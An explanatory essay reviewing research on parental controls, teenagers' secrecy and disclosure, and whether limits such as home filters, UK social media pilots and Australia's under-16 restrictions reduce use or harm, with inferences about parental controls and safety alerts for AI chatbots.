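Many parents install separate control apps in addition to using the phone's built-in settings. *Parental Control vs. Teen Self-Regulation*, by Wisniewski, Ghosh and colleagues, examined 75 Android apps for keeping teenagers safe online and identified 42 distinct features. About 89% of the features the apps offered served parental control and 11% helped teenagers regulate themselves, according to *Online security apps focus on parental control, not teen self-regulation* (2017). The public broadcaster KQED reported that monitoring made up 44% of the features and restriction 43%, while 4% helped teenagers cope with a risk and less than 1% helped them control an impulse. An app might alert a parent to a threatening message, but it would rarely help the teenager decide how to respond.

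Those apps are now almost a decade old. In 2021, Wang and colleagues found that 40% of the popular apps they reviewed still offered all-or-nothing filtering, and 54% gave children no way to negotiate a rule, according to a research brief from the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital. Digital Child's *Protection or punishment* reports that both parents and children thought inflexible controls caused more conflict than safety. They preferred a middle ground, such as a summary of the child's activity instead of a full record. Apple's Ask to Browse offers some flexibility, because the child can request a website and make a case for it.

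Children's reviews of control apps are mostly very negative. In *Safety Vs. Surveillance*, Ghosh and colleagues analysed 736 reviews of 37 apps by children aged 8 to 19, and 76% gave one star. Children complained that the apps invaded their privacy and blocked websites they needed for homework. In this and similar studies, some compared the monitoring to stalking, while others who struggled to put their phones down welcomed the limits.

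The 76% is probably unrepresentative of children in general, so the complaints are better evidence of what upsets children than of how many are upset. A child who barely notices a bedtime limit has little reason to review it, just as parents rarely post in forums about controls that worked.

*Parental Technology Governance* (Adorjan, Ricciardelli and Saleh, 2022) gives a milder picture, based on 35 focus groups with 115 Canadian teenagers aged 13 to 19 in a western city and a rural Atlantic region. Many had some sympathy for their parents' limits, especially those meant to protect their sleep or eyesight, but they broke the limits anyway. Three 13-year-old girls described dimming their screens, throwing a phone across the room or pretending to be asleep when a parent came in. One had hidden her phone beside the page of a book, but said she never did it again after her mother caught her and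 got angry.

Older teenagers talked more about fairness. Denise, 18, thought it was fair for parents to take a phone from someone who had bullied another person, but not from someone who hadn't done the dishes. Others resented losing touch with friends or being unable to get help with homework. Losing a device as punishment seems to have upset them more than rules about its use.

The focus groups can't show how common any of this is, but they suggest that a child can hide a phone from a parent and still be on good terms with them. A teenager who secretly breaks a bedtime rule may still tell the parent about a frightening message.

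### Blocks, time limits and monitoring

A block or time limit restricts a child's use but leaves their conversations private, whereas monitoring gives the parent information without stopping the child. Their effects on trust could therefore be quite different, although many studies combine them.

Restriction can cause serious conflict. Marsh, Chu and Calder (2024) interviewed 33 parents of teenagers in Auckland, New Zealand. Some described children who kept secret devices, opened hidden social media accounts or got up at night to retrieve a confiscated phone. One parent said their daughter had hit them in the face when they tried to take her phone. Parents also said they sometimes failed to enforce limits to avoid a fight. The researchers had recruited parents already worried about screen use, so these are probably some of the harder cases.

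Time limits may do less damage than a complete block. A parent can easily explain a bedtime limit, and the child gets the app back in the morning. This fits the sympathy that Canadian teenagers expressed. However, none of the studies described so far compared a time limit with a block in otherwise similar families.

Even rules that work can have drawbacks. Tilton-Weaver and Marshall describe a Swedish study by Kakihara and colleagues in which parents' rules predicted less misbehaviour but also lower self-esteem. More restrictive monitoring predicted that teenagers would feel overcontrolled, which predicted more misbehaviour and symptoms of depression.

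The best recent evidence on open monitoring is fairly reassuring. In *Parental Digital Tracking of Adolescents' School Performance, Location, and Finances*, Boele, Bülow and Keijsers (2026) surveyed 525 pairs of Dutch parents and adolescents aged 11 to 18. Almost all the parents (99.6%) used digital tools to track at least one of these areas. About 96% checked school performance, 90% finances and 66% location. Most adolescents accepted the tracking, though less so for location. Parents who tracked more tended to be more overprotective, but their children did not report worse well-being.

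This study helps balance the one-star reviews because it also included teenagers who had no particular complaint. But it did not measure secrecy or disclosure, so a teenager who accepts location tracking might still tell a parent less. It also surveyed each family in the main sample only once. Its findings may not apply to monitoring private messages, which reveal far more than a school grade or a location.

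Nuffield Foundation's *The monitored generation* (2025) uses the term "digital consent" for what separates collaborative oversight from controlling surveillance, and this consent is often missing. Some parents may also monitor secretly. The Digital Wellness Lab cites an American survey in which 14% of adolescents said a parent did not track their location when the parent said they did, though some of these adolescents may have forgotten. In another study the Lab cites, most parents agreed that children have a right to know about monitoring, but most gave their children no choice about it.

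Secret monitoring does not damage trust until the child discovers it, but a parent who reads something worrying can hardly raise it without revealing how they found out. The psychologist Ine Beyens, in Children and Screens' *Pros and cons of monitoring children's online activity*, says that checking a teenager's phone can help catch risky situations early but may also undermine trust and encourage secrecy. *Parental Monitoring in the Digital Age*, a handbook chapter by Beyens and colleagues, calls the overall evidence on monitoring teenagers' media use "limited and inconclusive".

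### Does the control cause the secrecy?

*I still haven't found what I'm looking for* (2013), the study most often used to argue that snooping backfires, followed 497 Dutch adolescents and their parents for three years, starting when the adolescents were about 13. Adolescents who felt that their parents invaded their privacy had parents who knew less about them a year later. For mothers, the adolescents' greater secrecy explained part of this link. Skyler Hawk, who led the research, told Nautilus that parents' highly intrusive behaviour "is ultimately going to backfire on them".

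Another explanation is that troubled families have both more monitoring and more secrets. In *A matter of control or safety?*, Ghosh, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2018) surveyed 215 parents and their teenagers to find out who used monitoring apps. According to the Digital Wellness Lab, authoritarian parents were the most likely to use them, and parents were also more likely to monitor children who had been victims online.

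Monitoring software can appear to make children more secretive even when it has no effect. Suppose there are 100 families with a lot of conflict and 100 with little, each with one child. The software runs in 60 of the high-conflict homes and 20 of the others. Half of the children in high-conflict homes are secretive, compared with a fifth of the rest, whether or not they are monitored. Among the 80 monitored children, 34 are secretive (60 × 0.5 + 20 × 0.2), or 43%, compared with 36 of the 120 others (40 × 0.5 + 80 × 0.2), or 30%. The gap arises only because monitoring is more common in high-conflict homes.

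*Mind your own business!!* (Hawk, Keijsers and colleagues, 2009) followed 309 adolescents and their parents over time and found that feelings of privacy invasion led to more conflict in later adolescence. Conflict also led to stronger feelings of invasion, though the timing differed between adolescents', mothers' and fathers' reports.

The most serious challenge to the idea that snooping causes secrecy is *Adolescent Perceptions of Parental Privacy Invasion and Adolescent Secrecy*, by Dietvorst, Hiemstra and colleagues. They surveyed 244 Dutch adolescents three times, three months apart, and analysed the answers in two ways. The standard method, which mixes differences between families with changes inside each family, gave the familiar result that adolescents who felt more intruded on were slightly more secretive three months later.

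The researchers then separated differences between families from changes within each family. Adolescents who generally felt more intruded on were also more secretive, with a strong correlation of 0.65. Within each family, however, when adolescents kept more secrets than usual, they later reported less intrusion than usual. The study found no sign that a rise in intrusion made them more secretive.

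Both patterns can be true at once. Suppose Maya always rates her parents as nosier than Tom rates his, and always keeps more secrets than he does. Comparing the two suggests that nosiness and secrecy go together. But in a term when Maya keeps more secrets than usual, her parents may have less to ask about, so she finds them less nosy. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. Tilton-Weaver and Marshall describe an earlier Dutch study with a similar finding, that parents relaxed their control as their children told them less and misbehaved more.

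These findings weaken the claim that each new act of monitoring makes a child more secretive. They don't rule out harm, because years of intrusion may have shaped the stable differences between families. The sample was also small and from a single school, and a quarter of the adolescents missed each later questionnaire. These studies asked adolescents whether their parents were nosy or butted into their private matters, which parents can do without checking a phone, and none measured the use of monitoring software.

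The closest thing to an experiment is a study in which Kakihara and Tilton-Weaver gave American teenagers short stories about parents who used moderate or high levels of control. The teenagers took high control to mean that the parents were intrusive and that the child mattered less to them, especially when the control concerned personal matters. Because the researchers chose the level of control in each story, existing family conflict can't explain why the teenagers judged the two levels differently. But the study didn't measure what teenagers would tell their own parents.

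A trial with real families is feasible. Researchers could recruit parents who want controls, randomly choose half to get the software immediately and give it to the rest six months later, and ask the children throughout how much they tell their parents. Random assignment should make the two groups similar in how much conflict they have at the start.

### Younger children and older teenagers

Research reviewed by the Digital Wellness Lab found that younger children felt more positive about digital tracking than older children and adults did. In a design study with 7- to 12-year-olds, most thought their parents should be able to see where they were, and one explained that parents could then "see if [kids] are robbed or kidnapped". Tracking, or the way adults talk about it, may lead children to think the world is more dangerous than it is.

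As teenagers get older, they regard more of their lives as their own business. Research on family conflict distinguishes matters of safety, in which teenagers usually accept that parents have a say, from personal matters such as friendships. Controls over personal matters provoke the most resistance. An approval request that a nine-year-old might see as an ordinary family rule may seem to a 16-year-old like a sign of distrust.

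Strict rules are not always harmless for younger children. In a Swedish study of friendships that Tilton-Weaver and Marshall describe, monitoring rules were associated with choosing less delinquent friends among older adolescents but more delinquent friends among younger ones. Tilton-Weaver and Marshall also suspect that children follow rules more readily if the rules began before adolescence and became part of the family routine. If they are right, it would be better for parents to start approving downloads when a child is 8 than when the child is 14.

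Rules can also take the place of explanation. For *Are Children Well-Supported by Their Parents Concerning Online Privacy Risks*, Zhao (2018) interviewed 12 families and surveyed about 220 parents of children aged 6 to 10. Parents often restricted or monitored what children did online and put off talking about privacy because they thought the children were too young. The children relied on their parents to deal with unfamiliar risks. A child who has only used a locked tablet may not know what to do with a friend's unlocked one.

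### Rules agreed with the child

If teenagers withdraw because they feel overcontrolled, involving them in making the rules should help. Tilton-Weaver and Marshall suspect that rules work better when parents and children make them together. They draw on research into parents who support their children's independence, but say the question still needs study. Selçuk and colleagues found that feeling overcontrolled predicted less disclosure but rules alone did not, which fits this idea.

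Evidence on software is thinner. Among the few favourable reviews in Ghosh and colleagues' sample, 12% praised being able to communicate with a parent or negotiate the limits. The Digital Wellness Lab mentions several experimental apps built around shared decisions or self-regulation, which appealed to both parents and children in early research. It would take a longer trial to find out whether children who use such apps tell their parents more.

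The clearest data on parents who monitor a child and then talk with them come from suicide alerts. For *Exploring Parents' Immediate Reactions to Digital Suicide Risk Alerts* (2025), Burke, Bettis and colleagues surveyed American parents who used MMGuardian, an app that scans a child's messages, web browsing and social media for signs of danger. All 217 parents in the final sample had recently received an alert about suicide or self-harm and were at least a little concerned by it. Of these parents, 32% first learned from an alert that their child might be at risk.

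Most parents responded kindly. Their most common reactions included telling the child they loved them, talking to learn more and acknowledging the child's feelings. About three-quarters asked directly about suicidal thoughts. While 72% said the alert had made them closer to their child, about a quarter said it had damaged the child's trust in them. Both could happen in the same family if a child was glad to talk but angry about how the conversation started.

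Burke and colleagues surveyed only parents, and the children might have answered differently. They surveyed most of the parents within two days of the alert, so the study can't show whether a child confided less a month later. The researchers also left out 73 of the 290 parents who had completed most of the survey, because those parents were not concerned after reading the alert. That makes sense in a study of how parents react to danger, but it excludes many false alarms, which may reduce trust without helping anyone. False alarms may be common, since parents in the final sample had received an average of 15 suicide alerts since subscribing.

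### Private questions to a chatbot, and alerts sent home

Research on how controls over AI affect trust has barely begun. Many young people ask chatbots about their feelings and health, but Common Sense Media's survey does not show how many of those questions replaced a conversation with a parent. Some teenagers may try out a question on ChatGPT before raising it at home, while others may ask it there because they would never raise it at home, and blocking ChatGPT would affect these two groups very differently.

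What follows applies the findings about phones and parenting to AI by inference.

Teenagers would probably object more to a parent reading their chatbot conversations than to location tracking. The Dutch adolescents were less accepting of location tracking than of school tracking, and a conversation about a crush or a panic attack is more personal than either. But many AI conversations are about homework, which is closer to the school grades parents already check. A teenager might reasonably accept a parent looking at how they used ChatGPT for an essay but object to the parent reading the rest of their chat history.

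Meta's list of topics resembles the activity summaries that parents and children preferred in Wang and colleagues' research. Whether it helps probably depends on how the parent raises a topic. A parent could start a conversation by asking "How's the history essay going?", but would reveal the monitoring by asking "Why were you asking about mental health on Tuesday?"

A complete block gives the parent no information about conversations, and a child who gets around it has something to hide. Common Sense Media found that most young people who see something unsuitable from a chatbot already don't tell a trusted adult. A child using a banned chatbot would also have to admit breaking the rule to report a disturbing answer. The Canadian teenagers' hidden phones make it plausible that a ban would discourage disclosure, though nobody seems to have measured this for AI.

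Alerts are the hardest case because the information in them can save a life. Burke and colleagues cite research in which 35% to 43% of young people who had harmed themselves or had suicidal thoughts never told a parent. An alert could inform some of these parents, but a teenager who knows about the alerts might stop confiding in that chatbot, or resent the monitoring and tell the parent less.

Suppose 100 teenagers have suicidal thoughts, and 60 of them would tell a parent if there were no alerts. With alerts, 10 of those 60 say nothing, so 50 teenagers tell a parent and 50 stay silent. If alerts catch half of the silent group, the parents of 75 teenagers find out, compared with 60 without alerts. If most of the silent group move to a chatbot without alerts and only a tenth are caught, the parents of 55 find out. In this example, alerts have to catch more than a fifth of the silent teenagers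 to leave parents better informed.

These numbers are invented, and companies would need to measure the real ones. An alert may also arrive before the child would have told anyone, which could matter more than the total. The example still shows that an alert's value depends on both its accuracy and whether teenagers keep using the service that sends it.

Surveys of what teenagers think about AI companies' alerts are hard to find. The closest evidence comes from BMG Research, which found that some children might be deterred from evading age checks if a parent could find out. That possibility might also deter a child from telling a chatbot about self-harm.

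ChatGPT's alerts should damage trust less than MMGuardian's because they contain no transcript, and because a teenager has to agree to link accounts and can unlink them later, so the monitoring is not secret. The teenager may not have agreed freely, though, if the alternative was losing the phone. Leaving out the transcript also makes it harder for parents to respond, because they have to start a difficult conversation knowing only the type of concern.

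How a parent responds to an alert may matter as much as the alert itself. Nearly a third of the parents in Burke and colleagues' study responded by limiting the child's access to a phone or device. Burke and colleagues warn that a child could take this as punishment for having suicidal thoughts and be less likely to speak up again. A parent who blocks ChatGPT as soon as it sends an alert runs the same risk.

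AI companies could test ways to help parents respond better to alerts without withholding alerts from anyone. OpenAI, for example, could send every parent the same warning but randomly assign some to receive a short script for starting the conversation and others to receive only general information. A month later, researchers could ask parents and teenagers separately whether the teenager would go to that parent again.

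## Whether limits reduce use or harm in practice

Bypass rates alone can't show whether controls are worth having. A teenager who knows how to get round a bedtime limit may still follow it and go to sleep on most nights. Another may never try to bypass a block on ChatGPT but get the same homework answers from Google, so the block changes almost nothing. Judging whether controls are worthwhile therefore requires evidence on what children do after a limit starts, and most of that evidence comes from web filters and social media.

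### How many parents switch controls on

In March and April 2026, Ipsos surveyed roughly 2,000 parents and 2,000 children aged 10 to 17 in the United States and Australia for the Family Online Safety Institute (FOSI). Among families with smartphones, 49% had parental controls on the device and 68% had at least one household rule about it (FOSI, 2026). A year earlier, the smartphone figure for controls was 47%, according to FOSI's *Parental Controls for Online Safety are Underutilized, New Study Finds* (2025). The earlier survey's figures for controls on other devices included 43% for laptops and 35% for game consoles (Fortune, 2025). The laptop figure matters for access to AI because many children have a computer as well as a phone.

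Surveys that ask about any control on any device find higher rates of use. In Australia, 29% of parents use no parental controls, according to eSafety, the country's online safety regulator, so about 71% use some. The ICO's figure for the UK is higher, at 91%, but it includes monitoring tools. None of these figures measures how many families have a control that affects AI, because a parent who has only blocked in-app purchases counts as a user of parental controls. Only 11% of Australian parents discuss with their children how generative AI can be used or misused.

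Depending on the control, between 81% and 86% of parents and children told FOSI that the controls they use work. This is weak evidence of an effect, because parents who found a control useless may have switched it off, and parents are often unaware of some of their children's use. In the same survey, 27% of parents said their child had used generative AI in the past week, while 38% of children said they had. FOSI also received funding from Disney and TikTok for this research, and its members include Apple and Google.

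Fortune reported that parents who say their children have less screen time are more likely to have installed controls. The controls may have reduced screen time, but strict parents probably both install controls and limit screens in other ways, and parents who use controls may assume that their children are on their devices less.

### Home filters and sexual material

Researchers have studied one kind of control, home internet filters, long enough to compare outcomes. In *Internet Filtering and Adolescent Exposure to Online Sexual Material* (2018), Przybylski and Nash asked whether children in homes with filters see less sexual material than other children.

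The first study used a 2010 survey of children aged 11 to 16 in 25 countries, nearly all in the European Union, with usable answers from 13,176 parent-child pairs. Parents told an interviewer whether they blocked or filtered websites, and 23% did. Children filled in a paper questionnaire about what they had seen in the past year and sealed it in an envelope. About 23% of children without filters reported seeing any sexual images or video, compared with 16% of those with filters.

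Przybylski and Nash applied to that gap a method that doctors use to judge treatments. If filters caused the whole gap of 6.7 percentage points, 15 households would have to use one to keep one child from seeing any such material over a year (1/0.067 = 15). The number ranged from 17 households for nudity to 77 for violent sex. The researchers had decided that fewer than 10 would be a worthwhile result. They also calculated that filters accounted for less than 0.5% of the variation in what children had seen.

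If the effect is real, the 0.5% figure makes it sound too small. A fall from 23% to 16% is a cut of more than a quarter, which many parents would welcome from a free setting. The bigger problem is that filters may not have caused the fall. Filters were about twice as common in the homes of 11-year-olds (29%) as in those of 16-year-olds (15%), and the younger children were far less likely to have seen sexual material anyway (8% against 35%). Even if filters did nothing, the published figures for each age would produce a gap of about 3 points, nearly half of the one observed, assuming the survey had equal numbers of children at each age. If filters caused the rest, about 27 households would need to use them to keep one child from seeing sexual material.

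In a second, stricter study, Przybylski and Nash registered their analysis in advance and surveyed 1,004 British 14- and 15-year-olds, each with a parent or carer. By then, British internet providers switched filters on by default for new customers, and 49% of the parents said they used them. In the previous six months, 39% of the teenagers had seen some sexual material, and having a filter at home made no detectable difference.

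The paper calls this conclusive evidence that filters don't work, which is a slight overstatement. By the usual formula, the true difference could be about 6 points in either direction. That rules out the 10-point fall the researchers were looking for, but not a fall of 4 or 5 points. Some parents may also have been wrong about whether their filter was on, which would make the comparison less reliable. In homes with filters, 14% of teenagers had seen violent pornography, compared with 7% in homes without them. Filters are unlikely to have caused this, but some parents may have switched them on after discovering a problem.

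Both studies compared families who had chosen differently, so neither could isolate the effect of a filter. Przybylski and Nash called for randomised trials, and Nash told the Oxford Internet Institute that she hoped the results would lead to "a re-think in effectiveness targets for new technologies" before their rollout. The British result is a reason for caution about using filters in particular to limit access to general-purpose AI, because sexual websites are much easier to filter. They have known addresses, and few parents mind losing them.

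### The UK's social media pilots

The British government's 2026 pilots are closer to what a parent would do about AI, because families used ordinary device controls. For *Social Media Intervention Research 2026* (2026), the research firm Savanta interviewed 309 young people aged 13 to 17 and their parents, asked most of them to live with a restriction from 2 to 31 May, and interviewed nearly all of them again in June.

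One group was limited to 15 minutes a day on each social media app, a second had no social media between 9pm and 7am, and a third removed the apps. A control group of 78 changed nothing. The restrictions covered Snapchat, TikTok, Instagram, Facebook, X and Reddit, but not WhatsApp or YouTube. Parents enforced them through Screen Time, Family Link or Android's time settings.

| Restriction | Kept to it fully | Mostly kept to it, with changes | Did not keep to it |
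|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes per app | 32 (43%) | 28 (37%) | 15 (20%) |
| 9pm to 7am curfew | 53 (65%) | 23 (28%) | 5 (6%) |
| Apps removed | 51 (70%) | 19 (26%) | 3 (4%) |

The daily limit did worst because parents and teenagers kept arguing over it. Teenagers ran out of time in the middle of conversations and asked for more, and parents who agreed then forgot to restore the limit. Some parents had mistakenly set a combined limit of 15 minutes for all the apps. The curfew ran automatically once a parent had set it up, and it often matched a bedtime rule the family already had.

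Young people in all three groups got round the restrictions, mostly by switching to a tablet, a laptop, a browser or an old phone. App removal was the hardest restriction to undo on the phone itself and led to the most elaborate workarounds. Some parents responded by confiscating spare devices or moving laptops into shared rooms. Many teenagers obeyed the rule and filled the time with YouTube, television or games. "It just transferred to other places," said one parent, who had expected removing the apps to reduce time on the phone.

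Families still reported benefits. The curfew group reported the most consistent improvement in sleep, with teenagers falling asleep sooner and waking less tired. Teenagers who lost the apps reported better concentration and more time with their families, but also the worst isolation from friends. Many families kept a version of the curfew after the study, but few wanted to keep the other two restrictions unchanged.

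The curfew hardly reduced teenagers' use, but it moved that use out of the hours that did the most damage. Teenagers sent their messages before 9 p.m. and caught up in the morning. The curfew would look like a failure if judged only by weekly minutes of use. A nightly limit on a chatbot might help in the same way.

The table is not a reliable ranking of the restrictions. Families chose the group they felt most comfortable with, and some later switched, so those who removed the apps were probably the most willing to do so. Each household could earn up to £100, including £20 for completing the restriction. Savanta did not monitor the devices, so a teenager with a hidden phone could appear in the first column. The month also included exams, a school holiday and good weather, any of which could change sleep or family time. On 15 June, before the last 75 interviews, the prime minister announced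 a national social media ban, which may have affected some answers.

Savanta describes the study as exploratory and does not claim to have measured effects. In July 2026 it described the IRL Trial, a quantitative test led by the Born in Bradford research programme, as forthcoming. That trial assigns restrictions at random and applies them to entire school classes, which would show whether teenagers cope better when their friends have the same rule.

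### Australia's restrictions on under-16s

Australia has run the largest test so far of what children do when they lose access to a service. Since 10 December 2025, social media companies have had to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts. The companies enforce this limit, rather than the phone, but children who lose their accounts can move to other services, as they could if a device control blocked them.

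The companies appeared to act quickly, restricting access to 4.7 million accounts in the first half of December, according to eSafety's *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia*. The best evidence on what happened next is eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), which compares answers from 803 children aged 10 to 15 just before the restrictions began with their answers in March and April.

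| Measure | Before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Held an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Used messaging services at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| Played online video games daily | 26.4% | 29.0% |
| Used Pinterest, which the rules did not cover | 16.6% | 21.8% |
| Parent unaware of the child's social media use | 23.3% | 33.3% |

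The number of children with accounts fell by a fifth, but the number using the platforms fell by only a twentieth, mainly because some children carried on without an account. About 13% of the children had an account before the restrictions and none afterwards, and roughly three in four of them (10% of all the children) still used at least one restricted platform. YouTube, the most popular of these platforms, works without signing in.

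Most of those who kept an account did so without a workaround. Half said that a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, 37% had an account that listed them as 16 or over, and 18% said an age check had misjudged their age. Only 7% had used a VPN. The small fall in use therefore results mostly from weak enforcement, and it provides little evidence of what would happen if the companies removed nearly every child.

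Other figures suggest a small effect. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* cited a separate university study, which found that more than 85% of under-16s still used restricted platforms. In August, CNA's *Social media use on the rise among Australian under-16s despite ban* (2026) reported rising use of TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat in data from Qustodio, which sells parental controls. Qustodio's customers are families who use such software, so the trend may not hold for other children.

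The growth in messaging and games may not mean that children replaced social media with them. Only girls reported using messaging more often, and they used social media as often as before, so messaging does not seem to have replaced it. There was no comparison group, and the first survey ran into the summer holidays while the second took place during the school year. eSafety says it is unclear whether children moved to other platforms in response to the policy or whether the changes were ordinary variation.

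AI chatbots, assistants and companions were among the listed possible substitutes for social media, and eSafety's survey of 803 children found no statistically significant change in how often children used them. Losing a social media account apparently did not lead many children to use a chatbot instead, though a survey of this size could have missed a small increase.

eSafety found no change in sleep, self-esteem, distress or wellbeing, and 65% of the children said the restrictions had made no difference to them. FOSI (2026) reported from its own Australian surveys that majorities of parents and children saw benefits for children's mental health, even though half the children had kept at least some accounts. Asking people whether a policy has helped tends to produce kinder answers than measuring their wellbeing before and after. The repeated measures are the better guide here, but three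 months of patchy enforcement is a poor test of whether less social media would improve a child's life. eSafety ran a six-month survey in June and July and plans to follow the families for two years.

The least welcome result is that more parents didn't know about their child's use. Some children may have stopped mentioning it, and some parents may have assumed that the law had stopped it. A parent who blocks ChatGPT could easily assume the same about the block.

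### AI needs no friends on the same service

Social media is hard to leave because of the other people on it. Teenagers in the British pilots missed Snapchat most, and WhatsApp was a poor replacement because many didn't have their friends' phone numbers. Someone who loses ChatGPT, by contrast, can type the same question into another chatbot and get a similar answer within seconds, without persuading anyone else to move. Replacing a blocked service should therefore be easier with AI than with social media, except for companion apps.

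The same difference makes an AI block less painful. A 14-year-old without ChatGPT can still find out where everyone is meeting on Saturday. The block would mostly not cause the isolation that families described in the pilots, and parents might have fewer arguments and find the rule easier to keep. This may be less true for a lonely child who uses a chatbot for company.

Restricting everyone at once also helps less with AI than with social media. In Australia, the share of children who said that most people their age use social media fell from 85% to 74%, and the share who thought those without it were missing out fell from 43% to 36%. Children have less reason to use TikTok when fewer of their friends are on it. But ChatGPT can explain photosynthesis to a pupil just as well if no classmates use it, and a pupil who keeps access while classmates lose it may gain an advantage in homework.

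Schoolwork complicated even the social media restrictions. Some families restored TikTok because a teenager used it for revision, and clumsy settings blocked YouTube links that teachers had sent. Most young people who use AI use it for schoolwork, so requests for exceptions to AI limits would be far more common, and many would be reasonable. Each exception would also restore access to everything else the service can do, unless the AI company offers a study-only setting.

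### How much use a control prevents

Coverage, uptake and resistance multiply. Splitting resistance into its two parts, bypass and displacement, gives the share of children's total AI use that a device control prevents:

prevented share = uptake × share of use on controlled routes × share not bypassed × share not displaced

Suppose a group of teenagers spends 100 hours a week with AI, spread evenly across homes. Half of the hours are in homes that use controls (0.5). In those homes, 60% of the use is through apps, sites and devices that the controls cover, which leaves 30 hours. The controls withstand 70% of that, or 21 hours. Of the hours they block, 60% disappear and the rest move to another service or device. The result is

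0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.126, or about 13%.

All four values are invented, but none is extreme. The example shows how a control that seems reasonably effective at each step can leave seven-eighths of the use in place. The phone's own report can also mislead a parent, because it shows a 70% fall, with 21 of the 30 hours gone, but doesn't show that 8.4 of those hours moved elsewhere.

Different policies change different factors, as the next table shows with equally invented improvements.

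| Policy | Factor it mainly changes | Change | Prevented share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 13% |
| Controls on by default for minors, or compulsory as in Texas | Uptake | 0.5 to 0.8 | 20% |
| A parental switch for AI answers in search, and limits on school laptops | Use on controlled routes | 0.6 to 0.8 | 17% |
| Faster fixes for software flaws, and accounts with correct ages | Not bypassed | 0.7 to 0.9 | 16% |
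| The same limits at every AI company, and something else to do | Not displaced | 0.6 to 0.8 | 17% |
| All four together | All | As above | 46% |

An age signal that reaches every app extends a limit to more of the ways minors can reach AI, and also makes them less likely to switch to another chatbot. Advice to parents mostly increases the number who set limits. It might also stop some children from bypassing them, if it persuades parents to choose a passcode their child doesn't know.

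The factors also affect one another. A teenager who can't get around the block on a phone has more reason to use a laptop, as the app-removal group did in the pilots, so some of the use prevented by reducing bypass may move to other devices. Default settings would bring in families who never asked for controls and may approve every request. The combined 46% figure is therefore probably optimistic, even if its assumptions hold.

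Less use does not necessarily mean less harm. If a block mostly stops quick homework questions, and a teenager in distress finds another chatbot, use falls by 13% but the most dangerous conversations continue. A midnight curfew could end the exchanges that keep a child awake while hardly changing total hours of use. Displacement can also be useful, as when a child moves from an obscure companion app to a chatbot with protections for teenagers, although the formula counts this as a failure.

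### What nobody has measured here

None of the studies described here measured whether device controls change how much minors use AI or reduce harm from it. The filter research predates chatbots, the British pilots restricted only social media, and the Australian survey covered AI only as a possible substitute.

A before-and-after comparison could mislead, because children's AI use is changing for other reasons. FOSI found that AI use among American children rose by 13 percentage points between autumn 2024 and autumn 2025, to 74%, then levelled off, at 72% the following spring. A state that had introduced controls that winter could have wrongly credited them with stopping the growth.

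A randomised trial would avoid this, but it would have to be fairly large. In FOSI's survey, 38% of children had used generative AI in the past week. If controls reduced that share by 13%, to about 33%, researchers would need roughly 1,400 children in each of two groups for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If they recruited only parents who want controls, uptake would be close to 100% and the expected reduction would be about 25%, using the same invented values. They would then need about 370 children in each group, but the result would apply only to families whose parents want controls.

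The trial would also have to count use on every device. eSafety's evaluation includes tracking data from smartphones, which could record time in AI apps more accurately than children can recall it. That data would miss use on school laptops and family computers unless researchers tracked those too. AI companies could supply some of the missing data by reporting use for each consenting child's account on any device where the child signed in. To measure harm, researchers would need to ask the children about sleep, distress and frightening answers from AI, and keep asking for more than a month.
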